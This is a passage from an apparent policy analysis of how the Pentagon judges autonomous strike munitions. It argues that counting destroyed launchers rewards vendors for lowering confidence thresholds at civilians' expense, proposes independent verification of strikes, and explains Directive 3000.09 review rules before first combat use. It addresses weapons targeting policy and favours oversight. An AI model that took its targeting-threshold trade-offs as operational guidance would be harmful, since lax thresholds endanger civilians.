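| Other vehicles destroyed | 12 | 1 |
| Misses | 18 | 44 |

If the Pentagon counts launchers, Company A wins the contract. If units also mistake half of the other vehicles for launchers, Company A's lead grows. Company B's quickest way to catch up is to lower its confidence threshold. After a few rounds of competition, the weapons on offer could be worse at sparing civilians than the original ones, even if nobody wanted that.

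Competitions and exercises avoid much of this problem because the organisers know what every vehicle on the range is. They can park rigs among the launchers, cut the link without warning and deduct many points for each wrong attack. At the front, a second drone could film what each munition hit, and somebody outside the unit could check the footage. That would take staff and slow the munitions down a little, but without it "combat performance" will mostly mean the number of targets that units think they destroyed.

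Directive 3000.09 also limits how far combat can replace earlier tests. Operational use counts as fielding, even for a prototype, so officials must complete the senior review or obtain a waiver before the first combat trial, unless the weapon is exempt. The results of that trial can help them decide whether to buy more of the weapon, but come too late to justify its first use.
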